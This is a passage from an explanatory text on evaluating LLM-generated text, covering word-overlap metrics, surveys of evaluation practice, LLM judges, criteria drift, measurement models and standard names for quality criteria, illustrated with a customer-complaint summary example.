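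Evaluators can also calculate the perplexity of generated text under a second model. This score does depend on the output, but it rewards predictable text, including repetition. "The company refunded the customer" may be a more predictable ending to a complaint summary than "the company refused a refund", whichever is true.

### Borrowed metrics and reading by eye

In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they always or often used metrics developed for a different task. A common example is BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Overlap with a good translation is at least some evidence of quality, because a translation must keep everything in the source. But a complaint summary has to leave out most of the source, and two good summaries may differ in the points they keep as well as in their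 wording. Evidence that BLEU works for translation is therefore only weak evidence that it works for summaries.

Academics borrowed metrics more often than other respondents (68% against 47%) but were less likely to believe that metrics could be reliably reused this way (32% against 53%). Many of them seem to have reported numbers they doubted. Pressure to be comparable probably explains part of this, since 77% of all respondents said they evaluated partly to report results in a paper, and reviewers know the familiar metrics. Just over half also thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. But ten metrics that all count shared words will tend to agree whether or not any of them measures coherence.

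Many practitioners also read the output themselves. In the survey, 77% always or often did so, but only 38% of those (less than 30% of the whole sample) regularly followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and picking the model that seemed better overall. More respondents considered this kind of inspection a reliable way to evaluate a system (71%) than said the same of ratings from crowdworkers (56%). Reading samples is often sensible, but if readers don't record which samples they read or what they were looking for, nobody else can check their verdict.

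### What researchers report now

LLM judges barely existed when Zhou and colleagues did their survey. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) traces what has changed, using LLMs to read 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three models answered the same questions about each paper, including whether it used automatic metrics, LLM judges or human evaluation, and a fourth model checked the combined answers against the text. Yang and colleagues then analyzed the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended output, such as dialogue and summarization. They left out tasks like writing code, where a program can check the answer.

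About 95% of these papers contained automatic metrics. To see whether authors said what their metrics measured, two annotators read 50 papers and checked 183 mentions of a metric. They found a stated criterion for 21% to 36% of the mentions, depending on whether both annotators had to agree. The figure was 12% for BLEU and 11% for ROUGE, the usual word-overlap metric for summaries. The sample is small and the annotators often disagreed, but even by the highest estimate, nearly two thirds of the mentions had no stated criterion.

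Authors who said what the general-purpose metrics measure gave different answers. Some used perplexity to measure fluency, others to measure coherence or style. Some used BLEU to measure coherence, others to measure relevance or content retention. So the confusion of criteria with metrics that Zhou and colleagues heard in interviews is still common in published papers. Researchers also still commonly borrow metrics, and overlap metrics remain standard in tasks very different from the ones they were made for.

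The criteria raters judge have changed more. Researchers who evaluate summaries now ask about fluency less often and about factual errors and omissions more often. Yang and colleagues see a similar decline in the use of fluency as a criterion in dialogue research and attribute it to better models. This is plausible because a criterion that nearly every output meets can't distinguish between models.

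The largest change is the shift toward LLM judges, which fewer than 1% of the papers used before 2023 and 46% used in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. The three-point lead of LLM judges in 2025 is too small to rely on, because the extraction pipeline makes mistakes. In a check of 110 papers, it missed almost no human evaluations, but about a quarter of those it reported did not count as human evaluations under the annotators' criteria. Most of these errors came from papers that were not about text generation, and Yang and colleagues later filtered out many such papers. Errors of this size could not explain the rise in the use of LLM judges.

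Human evaluation declined in dialogue, summarization and question answering as LLM judges spread. But when Yang and colleagues controlled for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). This is evidence against the idea that researchers are simply replacing human evaluators with LLM judges, but it isn't conclusive. Careful teams may use both methods, and some of them might have collected more human ratings without an LLM judge.

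Authors often had the data to validate an LLM judge against human judgements but didn't use it. Of the 679 papers that used LLM judges, 254 (37%) included a comparison with human judgements. Another 179 included a human evaluation but no comparison, and in about three quarters of those, people and the LLM had assessed at least one criterion in common.

When researchers did compare LLM judges with human raters, agreement depended on the criterion. In 70 papers that they read by hand, Yang and colleagues found moderately high correlations for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, with a wide spread. The low correlations may come from errors by the LLM judges, errors by the human raters, or different interpretations of "fluency". Researchers also chose which correlations to report, so the unreported ones could be lower.

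Yang and colleagues had to read these papers themselves because their software lost most tables when it converted the files to text. Human readers found about 14 comparisons per paper where the LLM found 4, and a disproportionate share of the LLM's were about overall quality, which authors tend to discuss in prose. The trends in criteria are also limited because the LLM that sorted 7,418 different criterion names into a standard list was given only the names, without the authors' definitions. It would therefore have grouped a test of grammar with a test of human-likeness if both teams had called their criterion "fluency".

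### How product teams evaluate

Companies publish much less about their evaluations. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people building LLM features at Microsoft and surveyed others there, 182 of whom answered the questions on LLMs. Nearly half (46.5%) reported that teams chose their metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% that teams relied on common metrics without considering whether these suited the product. About 77% recognized the complaint that manual testing was common but laborious. One interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" Fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the habits are much like those in the 2022 survey.

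Teams that build agents (LLM systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) also rely on human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of respondents with deployed or pilot systems used human checks and 52% used LLM judges, though only 31 people answered that question. In some of the human checks, an expert approves an agent's suggestion before it is carried out, which may prevent a mistake without producing a measure of quality. In 15 of 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark of its own and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Every case-study team that used an LLM judge also had people review some of the outputs.

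*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) uses two and a half years of data from working business agents and checks verdicts on whether an agent completed its task against independently reviewed human labels. For one agent, the LLM judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the order could be partly luck. Task completion is also a much narrower criterion than helpfulness, so a correct verdict is easier to define.

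*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2022 interviews. It draws on interviews in early 2025 with 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on other companies' models. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts, but only three were actively using LLM judges. None ran a full standard benchmark suite on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless". Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the system out and forming an impression.

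Vibe checks are also common outside product teams. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, and found that 82% had tested models this way. When judging outputs, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the answer fitted their work. Correctness also came first in the 2022 survey, although the two surveys asked different people different questions. Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote programming problems to suit a particular kind of user and had LLM judges compare the answers from that user's point of view. For several pairs of models, this changed which one won, while rewriting the problems without a user in mind mostly didn't.

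Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to LLMs and that researchers should support the practice instead of trying to replace it. Their argument is reasonable when the task is to discover what matters. One interviewee wrote down what he liked and disliked in generated stories until he had a list of criteria. But the value of an impression depends on who forms it. Another team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's tone until a young Black woman tried the chatbot and found it patronizing.

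Two habits from 2022 seem less common in these interviews. The practitioners tended to pick a few metrics they could act on instead of adding every available one. And 14 of the 19 described working out what a vague goal meant before measuring it. For example, "useful" became "saves money or improves quality". The group is small, and 13 of the 19 still found it difficult to establish clear constructs.

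One interviewee, who worked on case-management software, called a meeting about evaluation and found that her colleagues "were all talking about completely different things". They settled on groundedness, meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer, because it drew the fewest objections. A grounded answer can still be unhelpful, but the team at least had a construct it could name. When she asked what they would do if the score came out at 0.5, and whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product, nobody answered.

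## Why is quality hard to define for open-ended text?

The team that settled on groundedness originally wanted to know whether its product's answers were good. It measured something narrower, partly because "good" is hard to define, and hardest for open-ended text, where many different answers are acceptable.

### Many acceptable answers

Most requests to chatbots seem to be open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used a later model to sort them. The model classified 26,070 as allowing several valid answers and 8,817 as allowing only one.

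Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU work badly for open-ended text. The simplest version of ROUGE is the share of the words in the human-written reference that also appear in the output. BLEU uses the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

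Suppose the reference summary of a complaint is "The company charged the customer twice and refused a refund."

| Output | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "The company charged the customer twice and offered a refund." (wrong) | 9/10 = 0.90 | (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) = 0.71 |
| "They billed her two times and would not return her money." (right) | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0 |

The wrong sentence differs from the reference in one word, which happens to be the one that matters. The correct paraphrase shares only "and" with the reference. It has no two-word sequence in common with it, so BLEU multiplies by zero. (Some software adds a small constant to avoid this.)

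BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where some of these accidents cancel out, but they don't cancel out if one model tends to copy phrases from the complaint and the other tends to paraphrase. More references help only a little. If a complaint contains ten points of similar importance and a summary has room for five, there are 252 ways to choose the points. With three ways to word each point, that makes more than 61,000 acceptable summaries, even without counting different orderings.

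Texts can be compared by meaning instead of by wording, but a high similarity score may show little more than that two texts answer the same request. The scores come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers; texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Jiang and colleagues used such a model to argue that different LLMs give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, treating a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. Two summaries of one complaint would probably score as similar even if they contradicted each other about the refund.

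### Different readers

What a summary can safely leave out depends on what the reader will do with it. For example, a summary of a customer complaint might read, "The company charged the customer $80 twice. An employee promised a refund, which never came." That is enough for a manager who has to send the complaint to the right department. A lawyer who has to decide whether the promise binds the company also needs to know who made it, when, and in what words. Adding those details would make the summary better for the lawyer but slower for the manager to use.

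Averaging the two readers' ratings doesn't help much, because the result depends on who was recruited for the panel. Suppose managers give the short summary a 5 and lawyers give it a 1, while both give a longer version a 3. With three managers and one lawyer, the short summary averages 4 and ranks first. With three lawyers and one manager, it averages 2 and ranks second. The ranking reverses even though the summaries are the same and neither panel made a mistake.

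The company can deal with this by saying who each summary is for. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a harder time because it doesn't know who will read an answer or why. In an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, tailoring problems to a particular user changed which model won, which suggests that the reader can matter as much as the model.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Even readers with the same job can disagree about what makes a summary good. For example, two lawyers working on a dispute between a customer and a company may disagree about whether a fair summary should mention that the customer swore at call-centre staff.

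In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested concepts", such as art. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarizes his account, competent people disagree endlessly about how to apply such a concept, and not because they are confused. The concept both describes and appraises a thing, so evidence alone can't settle the disagreement. Gallie also said that the concept has many parts, that people revise it when new cases come up, and that the rival sides know others use it differently but share an exemplar, a case they all accept as the real thing.

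"Good summary" has most of these features, although it is hard to think of a summary that everyone would accept as the exemplar. Unlike philosophers of art, the company can decide that, for its purposes, a good summary contains the customer's request, the amount and any deadline. This fixes what the score means inside the company, but it does not show that a customer is wrong to think a good summary should also convey how badly the staff treated her.

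If evaluators don't define what they want to measure, raters have to define it themselves. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping by language models, relied on crowdworkers. Wallach and colleagues point out that these workers had no explicit definition of a stereotype and had to use their own. One worker might count a factually true generalization about a social group as a stereotype while another might not, and the final score would not show the difference.

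Raters disagree both when a concept is contested and when one of them makes an error, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two raters give a summary a 5 and a 2 for completeness, and someone shows the first rater a deadline that the summary leaves out. If she says that she missed it and lowers her score, the 5 was an error. If she says that the summary didn't need to include the deadline, she and the other rater mean different things by "complete". Adding raters will average out the errors, but it won't make raters agree on the meaning. If 13 of 25 raters give a summary 5 and the other 12 give it 1, the average is 3.08. A summary that every rater scores 3 gets nearly the same average, although nobody thought the first summary was mediocre.

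Most datasets have too few ratings per text to reveal such a split, but Jiang and colleagues collected 25 for each. They had people rate 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses per request, which gave another 12,500 judgements. Raters often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. The criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues concerns the claim that models repeat each other, not these ratings.

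Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all raters choose the same option and highest when their choices are spread evenly across all the options. Entropy doesn't account for how far apart the options are, so a split between 4 and 5 counts as much as a split between 1 and 5. It also can't show whether raters were careless, had different tastes or understood "quality" differently. Finding out would require asking the raters for their reasons or having them rate the same responses again. Careless ratings would tend to change the second time, while disagreements over taste or the meaning of "quality" would mostly remain.

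The same study found that automatic scores matched people's average ratings less well when responses were close in quality. For an LLM judge based on GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.434 over all 750 responses and 0.277 over the 598 left after removing those with the most extreme ratings. Much of this drop may be arithmetic rather than a weakness in the judge, since any correlation shrinks when the range of scores does. If the ratings follow a bell curve, cutting off the outer fifth would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.434 to about 0.30. The drop that Jiang and colleagues report for responses that divided the raters has a similar problem, because the average of a divided vote tends to lie near the middle of the scale. The ratings themselves are the more useful result. If a summary gets 13 fives and 12 ones, there may be two groups of readers who need different summaries, and an evaluator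 who reports only the average of 3.08 would lose that information.

### Criteria that change during grading

Readers often don't know what they want until they have read some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this problem "criteria drift". Their tool, EvalGen, uses an LLM to suggest criteria and write automatic checks for each. The user meanwhile marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with the user's marks.

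Nine practitioners who had deployed LLMs tried it in sessions of about an hour. Nearly all worked on the same task, in which a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which *most* entities were proper nouns.

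Participants also meant different things by the same written criterion. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another meant that it should return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hashtag character, and its results matched only the second participant's grades. The first participant worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs.

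Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find their criteria. They compare it with teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover what mistakes students make. They also doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. This is a guess, since they acknowledge that participants didn't have time for many rounds. The study had nine participants and one main task, which is enough to show that people's criteria can change as they grade, but not how common this is or when it stops.

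Later work mostly starts from drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes evaluation tools that make users state their criteria in advance, but adds that discovering criteria from outputs isn't enough for scoring. Users also have to compare outputs across score levels, to learn what separates a 3 from a 4, and need rules that cover every case. *RubricCraft* (2026), which names EvalGen as its closest precedent, keeps the LLM judge fixed and examines the rubric for faults, reasoning that a bad score may come from a bad specification.

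Some drift is just learning. A reader who has never seen a summary attribute the company's words to the customer won't have a rule against it, and adding the rule after seeing this mistake is an improvement. Wallach and colleagues expect people to refine a definition once they try to apply it, and Cronbach and Meehl expected the same of theories. The proper-noun example is more worrying. The participants may have realized that their rule was too strict for any real purpose, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Watching them grade wouldn't necessarily show which had happened.

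Drift is clearly harmful when an evaluator combines grades from before and after a change. Suppose 30% of each model's summaries contain a small slip. The company grades model A first and fails every summary with a slip, then decides that such slips don't matter before grading model B. A gets 70% and B gets 100%, although they are equally good. Refusing to change the criteria can also cause problems. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. This made the marks more reliable but less valid. The company would do better to let its criteria change during a trial period and then grade everything again under the final version, preferably with new complaints.

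### What kind of thing is overall quality?

Suppose the company judges its summaries on correctness, completeness and brevity, and wants a single score for overall quality. It has to decide how that score relates to the three criteria.

In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores. Each observed score is yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where η is the construct, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on that score, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. Coherence might fit this model, because a more coherent summary should get higher ratings for "easy to follow", "in a sensible order" and "clearly connected", so these ratings should rise and fall together. Dropping one of them makes the measurement less reliable but leaves its meaning much the same.

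In a formative model, the scores make up the construct. The simplest kind is a composite, c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where the x's are the criterion scores and the w's are weights. Another kind adds a term for unlisted causes. Overall quality looks more like a formative construct. Correcting a wrong amount in a summary makes the summary better without making it shorter or more complete. Dropping correctness from the criteria would also change what "quality" means.

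The difference matters because the standard statistical checks assume a reflective model. The best known is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a set of scores are with one another. For k standardized scores with an average correlation of r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), and researchers often want at least 0.7. Suppose correctness and completeness correlate at 0.4, correctness and brevity at 0, and completeness and brevity at −0.3, since fuller summaries tend to be longer. The average correlation is 0.033 and alpha is 0.09, far below 0.7. If the company follows the usual advice and removes brevity, the score that correlates least with the others, alpha rises to 0.57. But the quality score then ignores length, even though staff wanted summaries because they had no time to read.

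Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, states that internal consistency is not a criterion of validity for formative indicators. High correlations between indicators also don't prove that a model is reflective, because they can come from similar wording or a shared method. For example, a rater who likes a summary may give it high marks for everything. Researchers in other fields have often chosen the wrong model. Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003), in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*, reviewed marketing research and concluded that few studies used formative models even when they should have.

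No statistical check can supply the weights on its own. Here are two models scored out of 100:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Brevity | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 40% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 81 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 90 | 77 | 73 |

Model B wins with equal weights, and model A wins with the others. Choosing between these weightings is a value judgment about how much staff time is worth spending to avoid a mistake about a customer's money. The company could instead calculate the weights that best predict how quickly staff resolve complaints, but it would still be making a value judgment by choosing speed as the outcome rather than, say, how many customers get what they are owed.

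People also set weights without noticing. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average over all questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that this favors models that are good at law, though there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

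VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that the reflective and formative models are both usually wrong. The reflective model assumes a construct has one underlying dimension, but generally several parts of it have effects. The formative model wrongly treats a constructed score as a cause. For the company, this means that "overall quality" may have no effect of its own. Correctness prevents wrong refunds and brevity saves time, so the company should keep their scores separate if it wants to know what better summaries would achieve.

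### When an overall preference is enough

One could argue that choosing between two models doesn't require defining quality or weighting its criteria. A company could show staff two summaries of the same complaint, one from each model, and ask which they would rather work from. If they prefer model B in 120 of 200 comparisons, its preference rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. In making these choices, staff could consider things that no list of criteria would have included.

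This argument is good when the people judging the text will use it themselves, are doing their real task, and can see the faults that matter. The company easily meets the first two conditions. To meet the third, it has to let staff check the original complaints. The staff also need to want roughly the same thing, or the vote will again depend on who takes part.

With three or more models, a vote may not produce a winner. Suppose managers rank the models A, B, C, lawyers rank them B, C, A, and the people who investigate the call centre rank them C, A, B. If the groups are equally large, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

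An overall preference also doesn't show why raters preferred one output to another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) objects that a single score merges many dimensions without explanation and doesn't help anyone improve the system. Giving an overall verdict isn't always easier for raters, either. Three of the nine people who tried EvalGen found it difficult to keep all their criteria in mind while giving one verdict, and wanted to grade each criterion separately. If model B's supplier releases an update, the company will know that its staff preferred the old version to model A, but it won't know which of the old version's qualities to check for in the new one.

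## How can a notion of quality be turned into a measurable construct?

To know what to check when model B's supplier releases an update, the company needs a written definition of a good summary and a procedure for scoring summaries. Both rest on assumptions that are easy to make without noticing. Jacobs and Wallach want people to state these assumptions as a measurement model, which describes how a construct relates to things people can observe.

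If somebody measures a person's height several times with a ruler, the nth reading can be modeled as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. The simplest model of socioeconomic status assumes that status equals income (s = i) and that recorded income equals true income (î = i). Either assumption can fail without the other. The first fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. The second failed in the UK's Universal Credit system, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 appeared to earn £2,000 a month, so they lost benefits.

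A score can also rest on a definition that its users don't see. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But a person can commit a crime without being arrested, or be arrested without having committed one. If people argue only about how accurately COMPAS predicts arrests, they overlook whether arrests are the right thing to predict.

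### Four levels

Wallach and colleagues describe a procedure that makes such choices explicit. They adapted it from a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The procedure has four levels, shown here with their example of measuring how much demeaning text an LLM writes.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | Any text that could demean any social group |
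| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that says which observable things count | How often an output likens one of the chosen groups to animals, objects or diseases |
| Measurement instruments | The guidelines, raters, software and scoring rules | Trained annotators, a written guide and a procedure for adding up their counts |
| Measurements | The scores | A total for each output |

Systematization is the step from the first level to the second. In the example, the evaluators first choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then pick a definition, but a phrase like "dehumanizing or offensive associations" can still be interpreted in many ways. So they search research on language for patterns that a reader can recognize, such as equating a group with an animal. Each pattern becomes an indicator, an observable variable whose value is evidence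 about the concept. The evaluators also have to specify how to combine the indicators, and in this example they add them up.

Operationalization turns the definition into instruments. Sociolinguists would be good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups would have experience of such language, and crowdworkers would cost least but need more training. The evaluators then apply the instruments to a set of outputs to produce the measurements. Before relying on the results, they check them using the kinds of validity evidence described earlier.

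In an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a trained classifier labels the patterns as present or absent in each output. If an output likens women to animals five times, annotators who count would give it a 5, but a classifier would give it the same label as an output that does so once. A team could describe either method as "we measured demeaning text", but counting measures how much demeaning text there is, while the classifier measures how many outputs contain any.

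### Why arguments about meaning come first

Wallach and colleagues separate conceptual debates, about whether the definition captures what people care about, from operational debates, about whether the instruments measure what the definition describes. The two kinds of mistake need different fixes, and different people notice them. Someone with a disability might point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". An engineer might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. Fixing the bug won't add the missing pattern, and few of the people who could identify that pattern would read the scoring code.

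The separation also makes disagreements between scores easier to interpret. Some people define hate speech as speech that promotes violence, others as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. If two detectors built on these definitions disagree about a text, each may be right under its own definition. Jacobs and Wallach say that disputes over how to define fairness are really about values. They want people to have these disputes openly instead of hiding them in mathematics, where the people affected can't easily take part.

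In practice, the definition and the annotation guidelines are harder to separate. If annotators keep failing to recognize one of the patterns, the team may drop it for practical reasons. The score then means something different, so the team has to change the definition as well as the guidelines. The four levels also leave out the choice of outputs to score, because social scientists often start from data they already have. An LLM evaluator has to choose the requests, and a set full of questions about women and disabled people will probably produce more demeaning text than a set about cooking.

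Wallach and colleagues also answer objections they have heard in conversation. Some people say that current evaluations "kind of work", and they reply that this is no longer enough when so many people use the systems. Against the objection that AI evaluation isn't social science, they argue that the systems do human tasks and affect human lives. They add that using the framework doesn't require hiring a social scientist, and that it should take little extra work for anyone who already thinks about their assumptions. They concede that getting the whole field to adopt it would take a lot of effort.

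These replies are sensible, but none of them is evidence that teams who follow the procedure make better decisions than teams who don't. The 2024 version acknowledges that the framework is no panacea and that a better understanding of a problem does not automatically lead to better policy. The reply about cost is also hard to judge without working through a case.

### From interviews to a score

Suppose the company asks six of its complaints staff what makes a summary good. They say "short", "clear" and "accurate", which are too vague to measure. So the interviewer shows them real complaints with summaries and asks what they would do next. One clerk looks for the amount and the account number. Another skips to what the customer wants. A team leader remembers a summary that changed "promised to look into a refund" to "promised a refund", after which a colleague paid out $80 that the company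 didn't owe. Two people want to know how angry the customer is, but a third finds that distracting.

All of this belongs to the background concept. To narrow it, the company first decides that the summaries are for the staff who resolve complaints. Anger matters to someone who has to phone the customer, but these staff reply in writing, so the company leaves it out and records why. It then settles on a definition: a summary is good to the extent that a member of staff can take the right next step without opening the complaint. That states the purpose, but two raters could still apply it very differently. The company therefore defines three indicators:

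- **Needed facts present:** how many of the five facts required for the next step appear in the summary.
- **False statements:** how many statements in the summary contradict the complaint or have no basis in it.
- **Requested action stated:** whether the summary gives the customer's request, yes or no.

Under the second definition, a summary that accurately reports a customer's mistaken claim contains no false statement. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the company charged her twice. A summary that reports a double charge is faithful to her complaint, and checking her claim is the clerk's job. Without this definition, raters would have to decide for themselves whether to count the double charge as a false statement.

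The company then builds the instruments. Two experienced clerks read each complaint and agree on the five needed facts before they see any summaries, because otherwise they might list whatever the summaries mention. (Five is a simplification. The number would vary across real complaints, so the company would use the share of needed facts.) Other staff then mark each summary against the list, with the complaint beside it and the model's name hidden. In a trial with 20 complaints, the raters disagree about whether "early May" counts as giving the date May 3. The company decides that it does unless a deadline depends on the exact day, and adds an example of each case to the guidelines.

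If two clerks each spend ten minutes per complaint listing the facts, 200 complaints take about 67 hours. Marking 400 summaries at five minutes each takes another 33. A hundred hours of work is reasonable for a company that receives thousands of complaints a week, but far too much for one that receives ten. The company can reuse the lists whenever a supplier updates a model, so only the marking has to be repeated.

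The company still has to combine the indicators. Here are two summaries of one complaint, both of which state the requested action:

| | Needed facts | False statements | Facts minus errors | Zero if anything is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Summary B | 3 of 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A wins under the first rule and B under the second, although the raters agree about every fact and every error. More generally, let the score be F − wE, where F is the number of needed facts, E is the number of false statements and w is the penalty for each false statement. A scores 5 − w and B scores 3, so A wins whenever w is less than 2. To choose between these two, the company only needs to know whether one false statement does more harm than two missing facts.

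Staff can judge how much worse a wrong value is than a missing one. When an amount is missing, the clerk opens the complaint and loses five minutes, but a wrong amount looks just like a correct one, so the clerk pays it. That argues for a penalty well above 2 for wrong amounts, though a wrong date for a phone call may do no harm.

The zero rule gives summary A the same score as a blank page and doesn't distinguish one false statement from six. The subtraction rule lets enough correct facts make up for any error, including one that costs the company money.

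The zero rule may also fail when the company averages scores over many complaints. Suppose model A always includes all five facts but makes a false statement in one summary out of five, while model B always includes three facts and makes no false statements. Model A averages 0.8 × 5 = 4 and beats model B's 3. It would lose only if more than 40% of its summaries contained a false statement. The team leader who remembers the $80 would be unlikely to accept even one in five. The company could reflect his concern better by rejecting any model with false statements in more than, say, 1% of its summaries, and ranking the rest by how many needed facts they include.

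Wallach and colleagues treat the way indicators combine as part of the systematized concept. People who understand the consequences of the errors should therefore decide how to combine the indicators, not whoever writes the scoring script. The company should also report the separate counts so that readers who weigh errors differently can recalculate the result.

### Giving the criteria names that others can use

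These definitions serve the company's own purposes, but to compare its results with published ones, the company must also check whether another team's "accuracy" refers to the same thing as its own "false statements."

Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, classify quality criteria by three properties, each with three options, which gives 27 groups. The first property is the type of quality. For a correctness criterion, people can say when an output is as good as possible, for example when a text has no grammatical errors. For a goodness criterion, such as fluency, they can only say which of two outputs is better. For a feature, neither end of the scale is better in general, since a joke may improve a story but make a nursing report worse. The second property is whether the criterion concerns the form of the output, its content, or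 both. The third is whether raters judge the output on its own, against the input, or against something outside the system, such as a reference book.

A quality criterion is separate from the method used to measure it. In one experiment readers were timed, and in another they were asked how easy a text was to read. Belz and colleagues grouped the two together because in both, a better text is one that is easier to read.

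In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) offer 111 standard names for quality criteria. In 2020, it was considered unrealistic "for now" to expect researchers to adopt standard names. Belz, Mille and Thomson started from the 71 criteria that Howcroft and colleagues had identified, expanded the list to 92 with others from published work, and then added 19 more from a review of 120 recent papers. Each definition completes the phrase "A better system...". The taxonomy also has an interactive version for browsing the criteria, because the earlier list had proved unwieldy and hard to learn.

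Here are two of the company's indicators in these terms:

| | False statements | Needed facts present |
|---|---|---|
| Type of quality | Correctness (the best possible count is zero) | Correctness (the best possible count is five) |
| Aspect | Content | Content |
| Compared with | The input, which is the complaint | The list that the clerks made |
| Nearest QCET names | Consistency with Input; Absence of Additions | Coverage of Topics; Usefulness for Task/Information Need |

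The first indicator combines two standard criteria. One covers contradictions of the complaint, such as a wrong amount. The other covers additions, such as saying that the customer called on a Tuesday when the complaint doesn't mention the day. The company counts both, so its error rate would look worse than that of a team that counted only contradictions. QCET isn't entirely clear about whether the additions criterion applies to summaries. It notes that the criterion typically applies when an output should express everything in the input, which no summary does, but a worked example uses it for summaries of holiday accommodation.

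The second indicator fits less well. Coverage of Topics concerns topics given in the input, but here the clerks decide which facts matter. Usefulness for Task/Information Need depends on the reader, but it is a goodness criterion for the output as a whole. If the company reports its result as "coverage", it should say how it defines the term.

When a criterion's name doesn't match the question put to raters, Belz and colleagues classify it by the question. In one experiment on "naturalness", raters had to say whether a native speaker could have produced a sentence, which is QCET's Native Speaker Likeness. Naturalness, by contrast, depends on the situation. A native speaker could easily ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but the question would be unnatural in the middle of explaining a recipe. By the same reasoning, if the company's raters didn't see the complaints, they wouldn't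 be measuring consistency with the complaints, even if the form used that name.

Sorting criteria under standard names still takes some judgment. The 2020 scheme treats coherence as concerning both form and content, while the 2025 taxonomy lists it under content alone. Still, the standard names seem to cover most criteria. When Yang and colleagues sorted the criterion names in their collection of papers, they had to add only six criteria, plus a category for overall quality. Two annotators checked 155 of the assignments and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

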